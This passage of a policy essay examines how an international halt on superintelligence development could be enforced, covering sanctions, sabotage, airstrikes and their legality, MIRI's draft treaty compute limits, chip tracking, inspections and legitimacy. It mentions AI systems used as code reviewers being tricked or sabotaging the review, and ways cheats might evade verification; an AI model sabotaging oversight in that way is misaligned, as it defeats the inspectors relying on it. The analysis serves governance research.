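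Diplomacy works best on a country that needs something from the coalition. Taiwan was secretly working towards a nuclear bomb in the 1980s when one of its senior nuclear scientists, who had been informing the CIA, defected. The United States, which Taiwan relied on for protection against China, made it shut the programme down in 1988. But a country asked to give up something powerful will also look at what happened to others that did. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other countries, and Russia later invaded it.

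Export controls would come next, and they would be much stronger if China were in the coalition, since a country that could not buy American chips could not buy Chinese ones either. But controls do little about chips a country already has. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main nuclear exporters formed a group to coordinate their controls only after the test.

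Governments' willingness to restrict chips also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In December 2025 Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* defended the decision by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, so strict controls would cost American companies a huge market for little benefit. Progress did not plateau, but officials who believed in the plateau had no reason to want a halt either.

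Sanctions on the rest of a country's economy have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 cases and judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of them. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of their list, which had 115 cases, and accepted only 5 as successes. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept building nuclear weapons, but sanctions helped persuade Iran to limit its nuclear work in 2015. After the United States left that deal under Trump, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A coalition that wanted sanctions to work would have to keep its own promises.

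Disruption means sabotage, such as hacking a data centre's cooling system to damage it. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built. It destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months. Sabotage might work better against a training run, because corrupted data could spoil a model without anyone noticing for weeks. It would still only delay the country, which would probably move its chips somewhere harder to reach.

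### What Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes

Yudkowsky proposed the last step in an article for TIME in March 2023, a week after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, which he thought was too little. He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exceptions for their own armed forces, and to make agreements that would stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should be less afraid of "a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

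People soon shortened this to a call for bombing data centres. Some claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons or was encouraging individuals to attack AI companies, though he had written neither. He meant for states to carry out the airstrike to enforce an international agreement, and he later clarified that he was not calling for a nuclear attack.

The accurate version is still alarming. Yudkowsky also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. And the data centre would be "rogue" only to the coalition, because its owner would be in a country that had never agreed to the ban.

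MIRI's draft puts the same idea in legal language, calling such attacks "protective actions" and treating them as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members would promise not to retaliate if they were the target, but countries outside the agreement would have made no such promise.

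### Whether an attack would be legal

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. The International Court of Justice concluded in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's plan even if nobody drops a bomb, since the plan relies on warning countries in advance.

The coalition could not get around the UN Charter by writing its own treaty. A treaty does not bind countries that have not consented to it, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members might be able to consent in advance to the use of force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Such consent would help only against a member that cheated.

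The Charter allows force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think that a state may also act just before an attack. The usual test for this comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run would hardly meet this test, because it isn't an attack and the people running it probably don't intend to hurt anyone.

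A supporter of the strike could answer that some lawyers also ask whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. If Yudkowsky is right, that chance comes before the system is finished, because afterwards nobody will be able to stop it. But this argument would allow any sufficiently frightened government to attack another country over a danger that most of the world did not believe in.

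States have rejected a similar argument before. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that had not yet started operating, and claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and even the United States voted for the resolution.

The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to international peace, and it has interpreted "threat" broadly, applying the word to an Ebola epidemic in 2014. It can also impose rules on every country, including those that have refused to sign a treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against helping terrorists to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could order a halt in the same way, and such an order would be by far the best legal basis for enforcement.

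Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. An American-Chinese coalition would need the other three to support the resolution or abstain. No permanent member would let the Council authorise the bombing of its own data centres, and Russia could also protect a friendly country, as it did in 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

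The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authorisation, and no one could make it stop. A coalition that included both the United States and China would be even harder to restrain. But the invasion also shows the danger of acting on bad evidence, because the weapons programmes it was supposed to end did not exist. A data centre's purpose is harder to identify than a missile factory's, because from the air a centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a bank's chatbot.

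### When the other side has nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, including several that might keep developing AI after the United States and China stopped, such as Russia, India, Britain, France and Israel. Other countries that might continue, such as Japan and South Korea, are under American protection. An airstrike might be a realistic threat against a small country with rented chips and no powerful allies, but an airstrike on Russia could start a nuclear war.

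The United States faced this choice when Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson both considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964. Johnson's administration decided that the danger did not justify an unprovoked attack, and China's nuclear weapons have not so far led to catastrophe.

Yudkowsky would reply that it could not survive a superintelligence. Whether that justifies a strike depends on the numbers. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. If bombing a Russian data centre had a 10% chance of starting that war, it would kill 500 million people on average. To save more than that out of a population of 8 billion, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than about 6 percentage points. (Counting future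 generations would lower this figure, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors.)

To pass this test, the strike has to reduce the chance of extinction lastingly. If Russia rebuilt the data centre under a mountain, or if another country was a year behind, the strike might lower that chance by very little. It could then fail the test even for someone who is almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. For someone who puts the whole danger at 1%, no strike could pass.

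Force would be least useful against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If either broke the agreement, the other could not safely bomb it, and sanctions would hurt both. The most believable threat would be to resume the AI race, which might deter a government, but only one that feared superintelligence.

### What the nuclear record suggests

In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later nine have them, which is a great success by the standards of arms control. South Korea dropped its programme under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

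An AI halt with the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would be a disaster. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, cheated, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues list these four failures and conclude that their proposed AI agreement has to be stronger, because they consider a single superintelligence comparable to an all-out nuclear war.

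Attacks on nuclear sites have had mixed results. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors dismantled only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. When Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria did not retaliate or rebuild it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran responded by suspending its cooperation with international inspectors. The two countries attacked Iran again in 2026, so the first strikes had evidently not resolved the dispute.

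Persuading governments not to build superintelligence might be easier than persuading them not to build nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon protects the country that owns it, so North Korea's leaders were rational to want one. A superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its owners along with everyone else, so a government that accepted this would have no reason to build it. Governments that did not accept it would be harder to persuade, and they would have a stronger motive than any country has had for building nuclear weapons, because AI could also bring enormous wealth.

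A coalition would also have less time to change the minds of states that refuse. North Korea first announced that it was leaving the NPT in 1993 and tested its first bomb 13 years later, after several rounds of negotiations and broken deals. If MIRI is right that the next developer is only a couple of years behind the United States and China, a coalition might have only about that long to go from the first diplomatic protest to the last resort.

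## Policing companies, chips and research

A coalition cannot punish a country for a data centre it has not found, so much of MIRI's draft treaty is about finding AI chips, checking what they are used for, and keeping track of the people who know how to use them more efficiently.

### The limits

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Outside monitored sites, no cluster of chips could have more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

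Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The ban would start at a twentieth of that, or a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because they want a margin for better methods. They would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, since otherwise a company could keep improving a finished model. The coalition could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

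### What 16 chips could do

An H100 can do 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up 16 binary digits. At 50% of full speed, 16 H100s do 8 × 10^15 operations a second. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach 10^22 operations, the level that requires approval, in about 14 days, but would need about four years to reach 10^24, the level that is prohibited.

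Lower precision shortens these times. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but often good enough for training, so 16 chips could reach the lower limit in about a week and the higher one in about two years. Some newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, and if developers learned to train entirely that way, a cluster at the legal limit could reach 10^24 operations in about a year. The draft counts each low-precision operation in full, so lower precision would not let a company do more operations under the limit, but the company would reach it sooner.

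Better methods matter more in the long run. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the 16 chips become much more useful:

| Years of further research | Operations needed for a model that now takes 10^24 | Time on 16 chips, 16-bit | Time on 16 chips, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months | 8 months |
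| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months | Under 3 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 54 days | 27 days |

To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to cut the chip limit from 16 to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, the limit would have to be below one H100. After a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need fewer than 10^22, so anyone could train it without permission.

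Progress may be much faster than that. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper by Peter Barnett for MIRI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times a year, one H100 would exceed the limit in about eight months.

A fixed limit on training also misses some ways of making AI more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions letting a finished model work on each problem for longer, which takes no further training. Developers can also train a new model on an older one's answers, or adapt an existing model, usually with less than 1% of the original training.

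Other proposals would set the limit higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name an amount of training computation to ban, from MIRI's 10^24 operations to 10^27. The highest limit would be much easier to police at first, because reaching 10^27 in four years would take 16,000 chips, and satellites could probably find a building with that many. But companies could legally train models with about 50 times as many operations as GPT-4 took. And if training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over six years 16 chips would be enough to match the banned models.

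### Finding the chips and moving them

Under MIRI's draft, each country's regulators would make owners declare every cluster above the limit and check the declarations against sales records from chipmakers and server companies. The police would look for owners who had not declared their clusters, for example by having officers pose as black-market buyers. Intelligence agencies would mostly search other countries, using satellites, intercepted messages and informants, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's regulators to expose a secret government project.

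International inspectors would visit the sites and accompany chips in transit. They would also certify the destruction of broken chips, so that nobody could secretly repair them. Large data centres could stay where they were, with cameras and other monitoring equipment added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites, where their owners could still use them remotely.

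An appendix to the draft sets deadlines by size. The times below assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, and the last column draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites can usually find it if nobody is hiding it |
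| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Looks much like other commercial buildings |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Fits in a shipping container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very hard to find without records or an informant |

Except for the largest data centres, authorities would register each cluster at about the time it could finish a prohibited run, or shortly before. The exception hardly matters, because intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest are. However, the treaty's text gives countries only 120 days to register and move every cluster above the limit. The appendix is more realistic, but if it is right, every large country would break the treaty in its first year.

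### Checking what the chips are doing

An American company that wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations would have to give the coalition's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. Two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese, would then check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. The technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause.

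Inspectors could not take data away, but a Chinese expert who read the company's code could remember a good idea. A company with valuable secrets might decide not to train the model, so the rules could stop a lot of training they formally allow.

Most monitored chips would be running existing models. Inspectors could measure how much power the chips used and how much data passed between them, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require connections between chips that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train a large one with 2025 methods. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

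Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it, and they expect that cheats could get around it until it improves. The human methods are ready now, but their success depends on the loyalty of the people involved and how well they lie. Baker and colleagues were considering rules for thousands of chips running for months, so their optimism may not apply to a cluster of 17 chips.

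Export controls offer a chance to test some of these methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes one option, which is to time how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a five-millisecond round trip must be less than 500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had left the country, but not what it was doing.

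In-person inspections are more informative, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors arrived, that the inspectors saw non-working replicas, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

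### What they would miss

Koopmanschap and Barten think data centres become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The figure comes from a single study of satellite images, in which a program found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide even a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents.

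Purchase records help investigators find chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If 1% of those were in one secret data centre and were about as fast as H100s, they could complete a prohibited training run in a little over a day.

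A hidden data centre will also be able to do more computing each year with the same amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that chips' computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building that can run 10,000 H100-equivalents today could run about 100,000 in five years. This is why the draft would ban research on more efficient AI chips.

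New chips are much easier to police. Only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the production line to a monitored site. If a factory refused to let inspectors in, the draft would require it to stop making AI chips. The longer governments wait to start tracking, the more chips they will have to find.

Intelligence agencies that suspected a site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the coalition's Executive Council agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding illegal chips, since nobody can empty a large data centre in a day, but they would struggle to prove what the chips had been used for, because someone could delete a model in minutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure, which no country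 has ever used.

### Policing research

To protect the limits on chips, the draft would ban research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more powerful AI chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing diseases, would remain legal.

Much of the banned research needs little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Anyone could own 16 H100s without telling the authorities, and Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small.

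Scher lists 28 measures that might help. Companies known to have the necessary skills, such as OpenAI, could be required to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers, and reviews of their research before it starts and before it is published. AI systems could read a company's code and report only the suspicious parts, so that human inspectors would see few trade secrets. This would work only if nobody tricked the AI systems and the systems did not sabotage the review.

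Inspectors at monitored data centres would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a secret group that developed a new method on eight chips would usually need many more to test it at scale. If most large clusters were monitored, the group would have to risk detection or go ahead without the test.

Secret projects would be harder to police, and finding them would depend heavily on information from people. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly. If 10,000 people each had two interviews a year and each interviewer could do 200 a year, the coalition would need only 100 interviewers. Under the draft, an official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent mistreatment. That is a sensible protection, but hardly anyone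 would admit to working on a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

Whistleblowers therefore need a way to talk in private. The draft would give them anonymous channels, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

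Such a report can come late. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments had little idea how big the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. That treaty had no inspections. An AI treaty with inspections might do better, but a secret AI project could also be much smaller.

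A ban could still work fairly well without catching everyone, because most researchers want a legal job and most investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed to a tenth of its current pace, the number of operations needed for a given ability would take ten years to fall to a third. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers could focus on the best ideas. Even so, the 16-chip limit might stay useful for years.

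All of this gets much harder once AI can do the research. A secret data centre would then need few human researchers, so there would be hardly anyone to interview or report it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI does the research. That point may not be far off, since AI was already helping Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast by November 2026, according to METR.

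### False accusations

Checking thousands of people for a few cheats produces many false alarms. In 2003 the US National Research Council gave an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A lie detector set to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. Scher includes lie detectors among the 28 measures but admits that scientists have not shown them to be reliable, and would use the results only as a reason to investigate further.

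Even an investigation can ruin someone's life. The American government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear scientist at Los Alamos, of passing secrets to China, and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, prosecutors dropped the other 58 charges, and the judge apologised to him.

The draft makes a similar mistake more likely by treating anyone who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. That assumption is useful between governments, which can hardly prove what a rival intends. But each country would prosecute its own citizens under its own criminal law, and one that copied the assumption into that law could treat a student who miscounted operations like someone running a secret laboratory. To prevent this, prosecutors should have to prove what the person knew.

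Inspections can also clear a suspect. In 1998 American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might be building a secret nuclear site inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea allowed American inspectors to visit in 1999, and they found mostly empty tunnels. An AI inspection would often be less conclusive, because legal and illegal work can use the same chips.

### Bribery and cost

At $30,000 a chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, so its owner could easily afford to offer an inspector a $1 million bribe. Requiring approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector is a good defence, since each government would be keen to catch the other cheating. It would help less in the early stages, when local police and regulators would be searching for small clusters and might not want to close a business that employed their neighbours.

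The cost of inspection depends mainly on how many sites inspectors have to watch. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, which is within that range. If 1,000 data centres each needed ten inspectors at $200,000 a year, the inspectors would cost $2 billion a year, about 0.3% of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

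By the same estimate, between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres are large enough to hold about 100 H100s. Watching 20,000 of them in the same way would cost $40 billion a year, which is why Scher and colleagues want to move small clusters into shared sites. Hiring and training the inspectors would also take time. The US agency that enforces export controls already struggles with its duties, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the Trump administration's $450 million request for it for 2027 would be enough.

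### Military secrets

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have AI chips, and will not want foreign inspectors near them. MIRI's draft would let sensitive sites have fewer visits and more automatic monitoring. This may be the only way to get governments to sign, but checks would then be weakest where a government could most easily hide a project. If China kept inspectors out of a military data centre, the United States could not tell whether China was hiding a training run or protecting ordinary military work.

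Nuclear treaties are an encouraging but limited precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American and Soviet inspectors waited outside each other's factories and checked any vehicle large enough to carry one. They did not need to see the work inside, because a missile had to come out through the gate. Inspectors at a gate would miss a finished AI model sent out over a cable. Peter Barnett suggests using satellite images, power supplies and purchase records to check that chips have not gone to secret sites. These checks could limit the size of a secret project, but they would reveal little about what was happening inside a known military data centre.

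### Models that are already public

Inspectors cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A model consists of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could run such a model without breaking the chip limit. A company that has kept its weights private still cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

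MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues argued that the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That argument is harder to make about the best models at the end of 2026. By Raschka's measure, the leading open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public ones.

If someone released the weights of a model that could do frontier AI research before a halt began, inspectors would have to monitor its use on every cluster that could run it, including many too small to find. Scher therefore suggests restricting the release of such models. Governments could do this before agreeing on anything else, and would need to, because a later treaty could not recover the released weights.

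## Judging whether the enforcement is legitimate

A coalition might catch most cheats with inspectors and informants and still have no right to punish them. Yudkowsky thinks it would have that right if it used force the way a well-run state does.

### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky starts *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that the state fines people who don't pay their taxes, jails them if they don't pay the fine, and shoots them if they try to escape. As a child, Yudkowsky concluded that government is violence. He still thinks the law rests on force, but he now sees an important difference between a well-run state and a bandit, which is that people know they can pay their taxes and not get shot. Even a fairly dim person can learn the rules when force comes from a few known sources, such as the country and the city, but not when it could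 come from any stranger with a Molotov cocktail.

Under a halt, Altman would have one more law to obey and nothing else to fear. Yudkowsky wants the coalition to be just as clear with other governments about what would trigger an attack, so that they can avoid one. That is why he mentioned airstrikes in 2023. He thinks Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly because Saddam misunderstood how other countries would react.

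Yudkowsky admits that predictable laws can be terribly unjust, such as one that makes peasants hand over two-thirds of their harvest. A law jailing anyone who practised a certain religion would also be unjust, even if the government announced it years in advance and people could avoid jail by giving up their faith. Predictability is not enough to make a law legitimate, but it helps to separate better proposals from worse ones. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is easy to obey, because people know how many chips they own. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be harder to obey, because an engineer often can't tell what "could lead to" superintelligence. MIRI's draft has a similar fault, since the head of its technical body could widen the ban on research overnight. If national laws followed automatically, research that was legal one day could be a crime the next.

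### When the state breaks the rules

One reader who replied to the essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably and that private groups are always vigilantes. The reader's example was the English Parliament, which went to war with Charles I in 1642. Charles had governed without Parliament for eleven years, collected money it had not approved, and gone to the House of Commons with soldiers to arrest five of its members. The reader argued that Parliament had the better claim mainly because it followed rules that the king was breaking, rather than because of its official position.

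A reader in Russia described laws written so that everyone breaks them. The reader said that the Russian law against fraud is so broad that it covers almost any business, and that the authorities used it against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The government can then punish anyone it likes and call it the rule of law. A vague ban on AI research would give such a government an excuse to arrest any programmer. The ban might also work. When Russia's internet regulator failed to block VPNs, which people use to get around censorship, the government ordered IT companies to block customers who used them, and the companies started doing so. A halt could be effective in Russia without being lawful in Yudkowsky's sense.

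These replies show that force does not become legitimate just because a state uses it. They give much weaker support to the claim that a small group may use force against AI companies. Parliament, by contrast, had voters, though not many, and it published its rules and ran courts across much of England. Even a group that starts with the better claim can become as arbitrary as the ruler it fought. Parliament's army threw out many of its members in 1648, the rest set up a special court that sentenced Charles to death, and England ended up under the military rule of Oliver Cromwell.

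Yudkowsky's distinction is still useful if it is about how people use force rather than who they are. States usually do better by that standard because they have legislatures and courts, which most private groups lack. But the distinction doesn't settle who may make rules for the whole world.

### What gives an institution the right to rule

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) proposed a standard for judging whether bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council are legitimate. They argue that a body has the right to make and enforce rules only if people have a reason to respect its rules even when they dislike a particular one. The body does not have to be perfectly just, because people disagree about what justice requires and would never have an institution if they all waited for one that met their own ideals.

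They reject some simpler standards. Requiring every state's consent would give dictatorships a veto, and a dictator's consent is weak evidence of what the people want. Requiring only the consent of democracies is better, but a weak democracy may have no real choice but to agree, and decisions also affect people outside those democracies. A worldwide democracy would need a worldwide political community, which does not exist.

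Buchanan and Keohane therefore combine several conditions for legitimacy. The institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It should not persistently violate basic human rights, should do more good than any practical alternative, and should follow its own procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to criticise it, and be able to change in response. An institution can fall short on some of these and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough, and MIRI believes a race to superintelligence is that bad.

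However, they designed this standard for institutions, such as the WTO, that generally do not use force. A coalition that could sabotage foreign data centres should have to meet a stricter version. For a halt, their conditions suggest six tests: democratic authorisation, the consent of states, proportionality, equal treatment, review by courts, and a way to end the halt.

### Testing the US-China council

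The American half of MIRI's proposed Executive Council could have real democratic authorisation, since the Senate would have to approve the treaty and Congress would have to pass the criminal law. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out, and the other 6.4 billion people would have a say only if their own governments joined and were democratic. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that members could reaffirm a treaty periodically. A vote in each democratic member's parliament every five years would help, because the technical body might have changed the rules many times since the first vote.

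The treaty would bind only states that consented to it, but some would have little choice, since a country that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Small countries likewise have little choice about joining the WTO. Countries that refused to join would not have consented at all. Buchanan and Keohane think some objections from democracies can be discounted, because a body set up to prevent unjust wars can still be legitimate when a democracy waging one objects. A supporter of a halt could add that no country has a right to build something that might kill everyone else. The argument is strong if the danger is real, but other countries would find it hard to accept from two rivals that had assessed the danger by themselves.

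The council would have a better claim to legitimacy if countries such as India and Brazil had votes. The draft lets it invite other countries to its debates, but only council members would decide, and they would also pay the whole regular budget. Buchanan and Keohane criticise the World Bank for answering mainly to its biggest donors, and MIRI's technical body would at first have only two donors.

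Proportionality is difficult to judge because experts disagree so much about the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. A coalition cannot wait for everyone to agree, but it can prefer measures that would be reasonable even if the risk were 1% or 2%. Inspecting large data centres probably meets that standard, and the draft also does well to keep existing AI available and allow exceptions for medicine. The research ban is harder to defend because it would cover teaching and publishing forbidden methods as well as using them, so a lecturer could break the law without training an AI model.

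Equal treatment is probably the council's weakest point. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund was softer on borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. MIRI's draft would allow lighter checks at military sites, and the head of the technical body could exempt training runs that seemed safe. The United States or China could veto an exemption, but if a company from each country wanted one, the two governments could agree to approve both. Publishing every civilian exemption, with the reasons, would make such deals harder. Armed forces should have to obey the same training limits as civilians, even if inspectors check them differently.

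The draft gives member states a way to settle disputes, but companies and researchers would need one too. The UN learned this from its terrorism blacklist. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets frozen in 2001 without seeing the evidence against him. The European Court of Justice ruled in his favour in 2008, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people who wanted to be taken off the list. A halt coalition could set up an independent panel to hear appeals against its own decisions, such as refusing a training run. The panel could do much less for a researcher on trial in China, where the courts answer to the Communist Party and convict more than 99% of defendants.

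Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They add that leaders might first want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power, which could take much longer. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the halt, so either could prolong it for selfish reasons. China, for example, might not want American companies to pull ahead again. If the halt instead expired unless both countries renewed it, either could end it too soon. A better plan would be to publish measurable conditions in advance and let outside scientists report on them. Those scientists would need access to restricted research and the right to say publicly that the halt was no longer necessary.

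Most of these faults could be fixed without raising the limits on training, although a larger council would be slower. MIRI offers its text as an example for governments to improve. A version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its writers "are not well-versed in international law".

### Bostrom's argument for more policing

Bostrom makes the best-known philosophical argument for giving governments much stronger powers against dangerous technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

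Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could not keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it. It could not rely on deterrence either, because if one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world is governed very differently. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or halving the world economy for more than a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

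He sees two gaps in how the world is governed. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, and no institution can reliably stop states from acting against everyone's interests. To close the first gap, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that at $140 per person per year, this would take less than 1% of the world's income. To close the second gap, an international body would need the power to make every country comply.

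Bostrom also argues that governments may have to build these powers before they need them. A black ball might leave only days to react, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build and a treaty might take decades to negotiate.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is a fair reply to the example of bombs that are easy to make, but it is less relevant to superintelligence, because the fear there is that well-meaning developers will lose control. Bostrom mentions that developers racing to build superintelligence might launch an unsafe system because a more reckless rival would otherwise get there first. Competition is the problem in that case, so an agreement between governments would help more than making everyone wear a camera.

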